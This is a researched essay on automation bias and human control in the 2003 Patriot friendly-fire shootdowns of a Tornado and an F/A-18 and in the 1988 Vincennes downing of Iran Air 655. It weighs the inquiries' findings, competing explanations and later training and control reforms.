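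Patriot was not designed to check for an IFF reply from a target it had labelled a missile, according to a press report in *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), a collection of articles about the pilot. Raytheon suggested that White might not have switched on his transponder. If the press report is right, this would have made no difference once the computer had labelled his aircraft a missile.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

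After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but, as Hawley describes it, had them put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This put a human decision back into an automatic engagement, but the decision was about the launcher rather than a particular target.

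| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The computer recommends a shot but cannot fire | The computer waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | The computer selects a shot but cannot fire | The computer fires unless someone stops it |

When the false track appeared, the tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the order would have done only that. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

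Human factors specialists call this a mode error, an action that suits one setting of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. The director also made the mistake of taking the track seriously, and would have had little reason to ready the launchers otherwise. But accepting the track as a possible missile is different from deciding to shoot at it, and in semi-automatic mode the second look might still have exposed the track as false. If the missile had been real, the mode error would probably have gone unnoticed, because everyone would have wanted the launch.

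The final step was also automatic. The interceptor, a PAC-3, was a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was within the seeker's view, and the interceptor homed in on it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Riggs reports that their displays showed a destroyed missile and that they were euphoric.

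Other sources support parts of this account, but not its claim about the director's intention. Riggs independently describes an order to bring the launchers up that led to an automated launch. NBC News quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that this violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version, but the summary also says that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch, and Raytheon's filing refers to a decision to fire. If the director meant to fire, the case is a plain commission error.

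Hawley's version seems more likely to be right, because he led the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns and discussed them with the officer who ran the Army's inquiry. But he published his account 14 years later, and he is the only source for what the director had in mind.

### Evidence that crews had seen false tracks before

The false track near Karbala was far from the first. Official documents give the best evidence that the problem was known, although they contain little detail. The Army's information paper of September 2003 says that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told each other about "anomalies", but it does not describe them. Riggs quotes a more specific, confidential Army briefing, which said that a battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.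 The briefing added that sharing the information could have minimised the problem. This admission deserves considerable weight because the Army put the briefing on a public website by mistake and never meant to publish it.

In Kuwait in the weeks before the war, Riggs watched false missiles appear on the radar screens and saw an officer write daily reports about them. During one alarm, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. In later comments quoted in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Riggs said that some tracks had no object behind them, while others were friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles.

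He is less reliable on the shootdowns, which he did not see. In one part of his article he writes that the Tornado appeared as a ballistic missile, and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile. The British inquiry found that it was labelled an anti-radiation missile. He also reports "hundreds" of false tracks without giving a total, so his figure can't be used to work out what share of missile labels were false.

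A battle log provides firmer evidence that a false track could cause a launch. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which summarises Riggs's later reporting, quotes an entry from about 12 hours before the Tornado loss. A battery had "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override the system. "Space command" later confirmed that the track was false. If the quotation is accurate, Patriot had already fired automatically at a false track before it killed anyone, which makes the decision to keep the automatic mode harder to defend.

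A further warning came on 24 March, when an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he thought had targeted him. His missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. An Army lessons-learned briefing that the magazine obtained after the invasion recommended operating Patriot manually.

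Riggs's sources say the track looked highly credible and resembled none of the false tracks the crews had seen before, so knowing about false tracks may not have made this one easier to reject. Someone who has learned to recognise false tracks by their appearance may trust a convincing one more than a newcomer would. The next day, the same battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. The sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft.

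### The recommended reprimand

Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry had recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal letter of censure, for the tactical director. Both statements can be true, because commanders can decline to impose a punishment that a board recommends. Hawley does not say what happened to the recommendation.

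The board criticized the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, although there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this criticism an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, amid a widespread and exaggerated belief in the system's reliability.

He is persuasive about the seconds after launch. According to the Navy letter, the director could have destroyed the interceptors with a "hold fire" order at any time before impact, and the staff should have noticed that the target was taking evasive action. But White was hit less than ten seconds after he saw the launches. In that time the director would have had to realise that the order had caused a launch, notice that the target was manoeuvring, and abandon a track that two batteries had reported.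 Anyone who still believed the track was a missile had a strong reason to let the interceptors continue, since stopping them might kill the crew of Echo Battery.

The case against the director is stronger for the period before the order, because it rests on an existing rule rather than hindsight. The Navy letter says that the coalition's standing instructions required the director to "amplify" the track, meaning to call up further data on it, and that the director apparently failed to do so. Riggs says that one press of a tab would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but that the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check.

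His sources also describe a crew that did check the system's classification. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the label on the other Hornet change from unknown target to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were farther from the supposed threat and had more time. They examined the flight data and held fire.

Alpha's example shows that the check could work, but it might not have worked for the director. If the computer had mislabelled an aircraft but measured its speed correctly, the data would have exposed the mistake. If the track was a ghost of the kind Postol describes, the data might have shown the speed of a missile and made the director more confident. No public source gives the time between the first report and the order, or the speed the display would have shown.

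White's widow sued Raytheon, alleging that a Patriot malfunction had caused his death. Raytheon used the Navy letter to argue that the Army's decisions were to blame, though it had reason to select the passages that blamed the operators. In December 2008 Judge Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But he dismissed the suit before either side's account was tested in court, because Raytheon could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

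## Why Patriot crews trusted the system, and what the Army changed

When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army advised units not to use the system's automatic mode. By 2003 automatic operation was routine, and the Army was training crews to trust the computer's labels. The fullest account of this change comes from Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army had ignored his warnings against the automatic mode, so he is not a neutral witness. But an outside review and the phrases he quotes from the Army's classified inquiries support much of what he says.

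### From Safeguard to the 1991 Gulf War

From the start, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating Patriot. Development studies that Hawley worked on before 1984 suggested that the logic borrowed from Safeguard was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The designers included the mode anyway, because the logic was available and a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The equipment let crews use the mode against aircraft, so the restriction on doing so depended on units following the guidance.

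The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for these engagements, so operators switched to automatic. The Army at first claimed an 80% success rate in Saudi Arabia, according to PBS. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance, told CBS News that the best evidence supported only two to four intercepts out of 44.

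Even the Army's interception rate would not have justified trusting the labels. It measures how often Patriot hits a missile, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a track labelled "missile" is one. The evidence on the labels' accuracy was worse. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and CBS News cited a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. Patriot units also had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one instance would have shot down four F-16s in formation if their missiles had been real.

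Hawley writes that the Army came out of the 1991 war "very full of itself" about Patriot. The following year he summarised the research on people and automation in an unpublished paper and urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the only source for this remark, and a general warning like his is easier to get right than a specific one. He concedes that his profession is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting when or how often.

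### Rote drills and missing warnings

After 1991 the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Its board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, explains that units taught air battles much as they taught setting up the battery. Crews who performed the routines well thought they were ready for combat, but the routines could hamper them in an unfamiliar situation. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for this problem.

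Other Army documents describe similar weaknesses. The U.S. Army's information paper of September 2003 says that units' focus on a standard qualification limited their ability to carry out their missions, and that soldiers knew little about Patriot's start-up settings or how these affected the air battle. The lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive reports that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

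Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and Hawley found that warnings about it had not reached operator training or unit procedures. Crews could therefore go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

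Hawley also criticizes his own profession. Its early reviews of Patriot focused on displays, controls and questionnaires, and it did not change its methods as the operator's job became supervisory. None of the documents he examined mentioned the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although the ship's system had much in common with Patriot.

### The reviews of 2004 and 2005

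In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". He asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate, and briefed Vane in October.

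The team identified two main causes, which Hawley also describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). "Undisciplined automation" meant that designers had automated every function they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. Nobody had worked out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. "Automation misuse" meant that crews relied too much on the resulting system. The team was reluctant to blame the crews, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the underlying decisions years earlier.

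It recommended changing the system so that soldiers, rather than the computer, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing expertise, meaning the ability to think critically about situations that drills don't cover. In Hawley's view, this takes practice on hard cases, guidance from experts and several years in the job, so more hours of the existing training would not be enough.

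This method was better suited to explaining how an organisation came to trust a machine than to showing what any operator was thinking. Vane had identified excess trust as the problem before the study began and did not want another detailed reconstruction of the incidents. Hawley does not report interviewing the crews who fired or systematically comparing them with crews who held fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005) asked more broadly how the system had performed in the war and whether the Army could build the lessons into Patriot's successor. Its task force heard briefings from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, among others, between August 2003 and June 2004. The full report is classified, but the Board published a summary in January 2005 that called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended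 areas, and the Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

The Board identified three shortfalls related to the friendly-fire incidents. The first was the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was a largely automatic operating method, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". The Board thought this method would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units had to pick out nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties.

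The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. Both reviews found too much trust in the software, but the Board gave more weight to missing information. It warned that the data were often not enough to establish the exact causes.

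### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley puts the fratricide rate at 18% and calls it unacceptable. But 11 engagements are too few to estimate precisely how often Patriot makes mistakes. Even if they were a random sample of all possible engagements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

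The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had hit 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the rate would have been 100%. Per coalition sortie, the rate was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board considered how many opportunities for error there were. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could have led to a shootdown.

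Sources differ on the total number of engagements. CBS News counted 12, three of them with friendly aircraft, and may have included the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys, though some engagements may have involved more than one volley.

Separating the engagements by label is more useful, although the numbers become even smaller. Of the ten tracks that crews engaged as ballistic missiles, nine really were ballistic missiles. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so the Patriot crew that fired on it trusted a label that no successful engagement in the campaign supported. Ten years later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, was still asking the Army to test Patriot in flight against an anti-radiation missile target, and the request was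 still open in its report for 2017.

Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, but this was weak evidence that its automatic mode was safe. Even if campaigns of this size produced two such shootdowns on average, about one in seven would have none.

### Whether the crews knew that Patriot was unreliable

According to Jovchevski and colleagues (2026), investigations found that some of the displays were incorrect and that operators complied with the automated classification "despite observing that the system was unreliable". If so, the shootdowns look like strong automation bias, in which people follow a machine even after seeing evidence against it.

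The article gives no source for that sentence. The sentence before it cites Cummings's 2004 paper for the deaths of the three aircrew. Cummings wrote that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that the operators lacked training. This does not mean that the operators had noticed the errors and fired anyway.

The published findings do not support the stronger claim that crews fired despite doubts. The Ministry of Defence describes nothing on the display of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado that contradicted the label. According to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the crews in the second shootdown grew more confident. The Defense Science Board does not mention any crew that fired despite doubts. The classified reports could contain such a finding, but Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries, and he describes a community that still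 believed Patriot would not make this kind of mistake.

The claim is more accurate for the battalion involved in the second shootdown. Riggs saw its soldiers struggling to tell false tracks from real ones for weeks before the invasion. According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*, soldiers tried to check whether targets were real by calling other batteries on malfunctioning mobile phones. This also suggests that soldiers trusted Patriot less than Vane believed. But soldiers who know that a system sometimes makes mistakes may still have no evidence that it is wrong about a particular track. Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April looked unlike the earlier false ones. No published account says whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had seen any false tracks.

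*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes the milder claim that Army investigators found automation bias to be a factor in both shootdowns. This is closer to the available evidence, but it combines two sources. In Hawley's account, the phrase "trusting the system without question" appears to come from the boards of inquiry, while he takes the term "automation bias" from the research literature. On the public record, the boards described a culture of trust, and the Army's psychologists diagnosed automation bias.

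### Automation bias and the competing explanations

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, and both shootdowns fit that definition fairly easily. They fit less well under the stricter definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, because it is not clear that anyone in either case had ready access to evidence against the label. Much of the disagreement over the term is therefore about its definition. Whether less trust would have prevented the shootdowns is a separate question, and they have at least four other possible explanations.

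| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in the label | The Army taught crews to trust the system, and Echo Battery held fire the next day when its officers no longer did | The crews had little information that contradicted the label |
| Obedience to doctrine | Crews learned to engage early, and the Tornado crew followed the rules | Alpha Battery held fire despite orders to launch |
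| Missing information | The Tornado battery had no data link, and the AWACS track did not reach the people deciding about the Hornet | The director could have called up further track data, if there was time |
| Too little time | Alpha Battery had longer, checked the data and held fire | The Tornado crew had about a minute, according to the British inquiry |
| Reasonable reliance | Most ballistic missile engagements were correct, and crews did not know about the earlier test failures | Some crews had seen many false tracks |

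The two cases in which a battery held fire offer the closest available comparison. Alpha had the same kind of equipment and training as Echo but more time, which suggests that time mattered. Trust also seems to have mattered, because Echo itself held fire a day later, after its officers had lost confidence in the system. Both comparisons are limited by other differences. Alpha was farther from the supposed threat, and Echo's screens showed 15 missiles at once on the later occasion, which may have been implausible enough to arouse suspicion on its own.

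Hawley's 2007 report says the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put the figure at about a minute. Hawley presents the case as an example of a ballistic missile engagement, although his report also says the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The British figure is more convincing, but the two could refer to different things, such as the time available for the decision and the time the crew took. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in firing decisions without adding much delay.

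Crews' trust in the system is hard to separate from obedience, because doctrine told them to trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish automation bias from deference that an institution encourages. They cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software that many of them considered unreliable, because it reduced their professional risk. A Patriot crew could similarly follow the system's label to stay within procedure. But the published accounts of both shootdowns describe people who thought a missile was coming, so the crews do not seem to have followed the label without believing it.

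Whether the crews' reliance on Patriot was reasonable depends on whether it is judged by what they knew or by what the Army knew. The crews knew the system's reputation and their own training, while the Army also had test results showing that it misclassified tracks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Relying on a consistently accurate system can be sensible most of the time, but the habit makes it harder for an operator to catch the rare error.

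Missing information is the best single explanation of the Tornado shootdown, although trust in the system also made the crew less likely to wait. The second shootdown had more to do with time pressure, misleading agreement between batteries and, if Hawley is right, confusion about the mode. Both crews worked in a culture of automation bias, in the broad sense, but that alone does not explain either shootdown.

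### New limits on firing

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed the first major restriction. After the Hornet was lost, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the engagement. These controllers were outside the battery and could draw on more information about the airspace. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so Hawley considers that the rule effectively stopped Patriot from taking part in the fighting. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

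The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby. Operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement, while the rest of the process remains automated. If Hawley's account of the second shootdown is correct, Weapon Safe would have prevented the order to ready the launchers from starting an automatic launch. It would not have stopped a crew that believed the label and consented to the engagement, as the crew that shot down the Tornado probably did.

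Other changes gave people more information and oversight. In December 2004, the U.S. Army announced that it was fitting satellite radios to battalion command centres to give them voice and data links to the headquarters responsible for identification and engagement. It also improved the classification software. In 2006 it tested a larger battalion centre, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, that could take over firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van. After that test, DOT&E reported that Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002, though some problems remained.

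The same test showed that some of the human problems had changed little. Hawley's team found that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so it was hard to tell how much the equipment was at fault. The official request to release the software still mostly ignored the human-performance problems.

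### Training after 2003

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. It added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, and instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how. His team also worked with the Air Defense School on a trial course built around deliberate practice, with expert soldiers as instructors. The results were positive, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. However, there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment.

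Later tests support his concern. DOT&E found in 2013 that training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements, as in the two previous user tests. Many experienced operators had left the test unit for units about to deploy, so the result may partly reflect an unusually inexperienced group. But DOT&E still listed better training as an open recommendation in its reports for 2014, 2015 and 2017. In its report for 2018, it found "long-standing shortfalls" in training with the next version of the software, as well as new problems in how people and the system worked together.

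Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still had not substantially lengthened Patriot training and that most of the changes were additions to old courses. He found that operators continued to move to other jobs before they became fully proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when a test departed from its script. He also doubted the value of requiring "positive human control", because in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

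Hawley has remarked that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because a crew that cannot judge a label will tend to approve it, so requiring approval adds little protection. The remark is too strong if taken literally, since such a crew can still hesitate or refuse, and under Weapon Safe the system does not fire without consent. Hawley's more serious doubt is whether any amount of training would be enough. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who must watch a highly automated system for hours and then correct it within seconds.

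He wants crews to learn from experience when the automation deserves trust and when it needs closer checking, because a general instruction to trust or doubt it cannot teach them this. He does not conclude that crews should approve every shot by hand, since operators who trusted the system too little could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once and let missiles through.

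## Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. The crew of the Vincennes thought it was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system show that it tracked the airliner accurately throughout.

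Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for US Central Command. His report forms the body of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which also contains comments on the report by General George Crist, head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Unlike the investigators of the second Patriot shootdown, Fogarty had electronic recordings. Aegis had stored the radar and IFF data and many of the operators' button presses, but not the actions at the consoles of the captain and his two senior advisers.

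### From take-off to launch

In early July 1988, the US Navy was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and its crews had reason to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi jet had hit the unprepared frigate USS Stark a year earlier. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats fired in the direction of the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. They were still fighting when Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

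Distances in the timeline below are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | The airliner, from the ship's recordings | In the Vincennes's combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and an F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
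| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, about 11,200 feet | Late in this minute, the captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Between 12 and 10 miles, above 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
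| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

A sailor gave the airliner its first label, following the task force's instructions to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The ship's computer had an automatic identification rule switched on, but it applied only to tracks moving at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

The F-14 label came from an IFF reading taken from the wrong patch of airspace. The identification supervisor's console displayed replies from one selected patch at a time. When he selected the airliner, that patch was over Bandar Abbas, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. The supervisor saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with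 a code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded only one code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode 3, a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. The control tower had assigned that code before take-off.

The supervisor had also checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. An F-14 was a plausible guess, since F-14s had flown patrols from Bandar Abbas on six of the previous eight mornings.

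The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty's summary lists five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox lists seven and three. The Navy briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an "unidentified aircraft", so a pilot who did hear them might not have known they were for him. His silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, like the Tornado's failure to answer IFF.

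In the last half minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on as fact. Small read-outs on both men's consoles showed the altitude rising.

Captain Will Rogers later gave 16 reasons for treating the aircraft as hostile. This section compares the most important ones about the aircraft's behaviour with the evidence.

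| What Rogers believed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had sent a military IFF code used by F-14s | False. Aegis received only Mode 3, code 6760, from it |
| It was descending | False. It climbed until the missiles hit |
| It was speeding up | True, from about 350 to 385 knots, which was close to an Airbus's normal climbing speed |
| It was coming straight at the ship | True, but the ship was only a mile from the centre line of the airliner's route |
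| It was off the centre of the air corridor | True by more than three miles, but the corridor extended ten miles to each side |
| It ignored warnings | It did not reply, but had probably not heard them |
| It gave off no radar signals, though an F-14 can fly with its radar off | True, but the ship would have had difficulty detecting an Airbus's weather radar at that angle |

The true items on this list fitted an airliner at least as well as an attacker. The two false ones, the F-14 report and the report of a rapid descent, pointed most strongly to an attacker, but the reviewers disagreed about whether they had changed the outcome. Crowe thought they had not, arguing that without the F-14 report the contact would still have been an assumed enemy approaching a ship in combat. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

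Crist's view is more persuasive. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence. An accurate report that it was above 12,000 feet and climbing would have given him another reason to wait, although not for long, because the aircraft was covering about six miles a minute and he wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles.

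### Track 4474 and track 4131

One explanation for the reports of descent is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers, reconstructs the sequence:

1. The Vincennes detected the airliner at 06:47 and gave it the number 4474.
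2. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link, eventually as 4131. This number was not from the Sides's own block.
3. The Vincennes's computer recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft. It merged them under 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.
4. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack jet. The British warship HMS Manchester then joined the link, and the A-6 appeared in the Vincennes's system as 4474.
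5. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console displayed the A-6, which was descending at about 450 knots.

Rogers thus received an accurate answer about a different aircraft, more than 100 miles away. In Cox's shorter account, the computer itself reassigned track number 4474 to the Navy jet. Dotterway's version is more likely, because Fogarty's timeline also records the Manchester reporting 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman.

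The recordings show that someone made this mistake or a similar one. During the minute after 06:52, an operator at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds. That track was the A-6, which was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, which is much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's.

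Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on the link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at the same time. That leaves open whether someone looked up 4474 after it was reused. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper on the inquiries, Roberts (1992) reports Rogers as saying that Fogarty's team had been briefed on the track numbers. Roberts found no sign that the report fully included this information.

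The mix-up does not fully explain the reports of descent. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the look-up, and by Fogarty's timing, the reports of descent that reached Rogers began after that, at roughly 06:53:45. The read-out for 4474 would also have shown an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, when the airliner was close by to the north. The mix-up could have created an early impression of a descent, and two operators did remember a descent starting at 20 miles or more. But it cannot explain why the information coordinator kept reporting a descent while his own console showed the correct altitude. *The Vincennes incident*, a later article on the same theory, presents the mix-up as one possible explanation.

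### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty's main explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously fit the data to an event they already expect. He had asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories did not match the recordings. On this account, the information coordinator became convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and he perceived a dive because he expected an attacker to dive and accelerate. The crew's recent experience would have encouraged the expectation of an attack. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial.

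Rogers objected that five people at five consoles had seen the descent. Roberts quotes the medical team, from Rogers's book, who called it "highly implausible" that so many experienced operators would misperceive the same data. The objection is strong only if the five reached their conclusions independently. Crowe doubted that they had, and many of them were listening to the same voice circuit, on which the coordinator repeated his reports at every pause. Their agreement is no stronger confirmation than the matching reports of the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

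Some of the five may also have remembered a real descent but placed it too early. Several of the crew recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship's first detailed report gave that figure for the moment of engagement. According to the recordings, the airliner was well above 12,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, and it fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after they hit. Fogarty explained one crew member's memory this way, and the same may be true of others.

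He also suggested a simpler explanation for the coordinator's behaviour. The aircraft's distance was falling while its altitude rose, and the coordinator may have confused the two figures or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Nobody recorded the internal circuit, so no one can check. Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, but Fogarty reached it partly because he had no other explanation for the mismatch. Roberts complains that people soon treated it as fact. Five psychologists who had read the report told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded a Navy research programme on decisions under stress.

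### Whether this was over-acceptance of automation

The Vincennes case fits the definition of over-acceptance poorly, because people supplied both hostile labels. The computer's data were the best evidence against those labels. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The air-defence adviser said of his own reasoning, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people and thought them reliable.

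Automation played a small part in the report that the aircraft was an F-14. The supervisor accepted a reading from his IFF console without noticing which area of airspace it came from, which is a commission error. The information coordinator correctly queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode 3 response, but the F-14 label stayed. Another operator had typed the label, one sailor's guess, beside the track on the large screens, where it appeared among the computer's own data. Crist wrote that entering the label into the system had made it a "positive, authoritative identification".

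Contrary evidence was far more accessible than in either Patriot case, since the adviser only had to glance at the console in front of him. But his error was not automation bias, because the claim he left unchecked came from a colleague rather than from the computer. The lesson the Army drew from 2003, that operators should question the computer's labels, would not have helped prevent the shootdown of Flight 655.

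Trust in Aegis mattered more outside the ship than aboard it. The task force commander, in Bahrain, had no usable live data link and could not check the Vincennes's reports. Fogarty lists the commander's confidence in Aegis and in Rogers among the reasons he agreed to the engagement.

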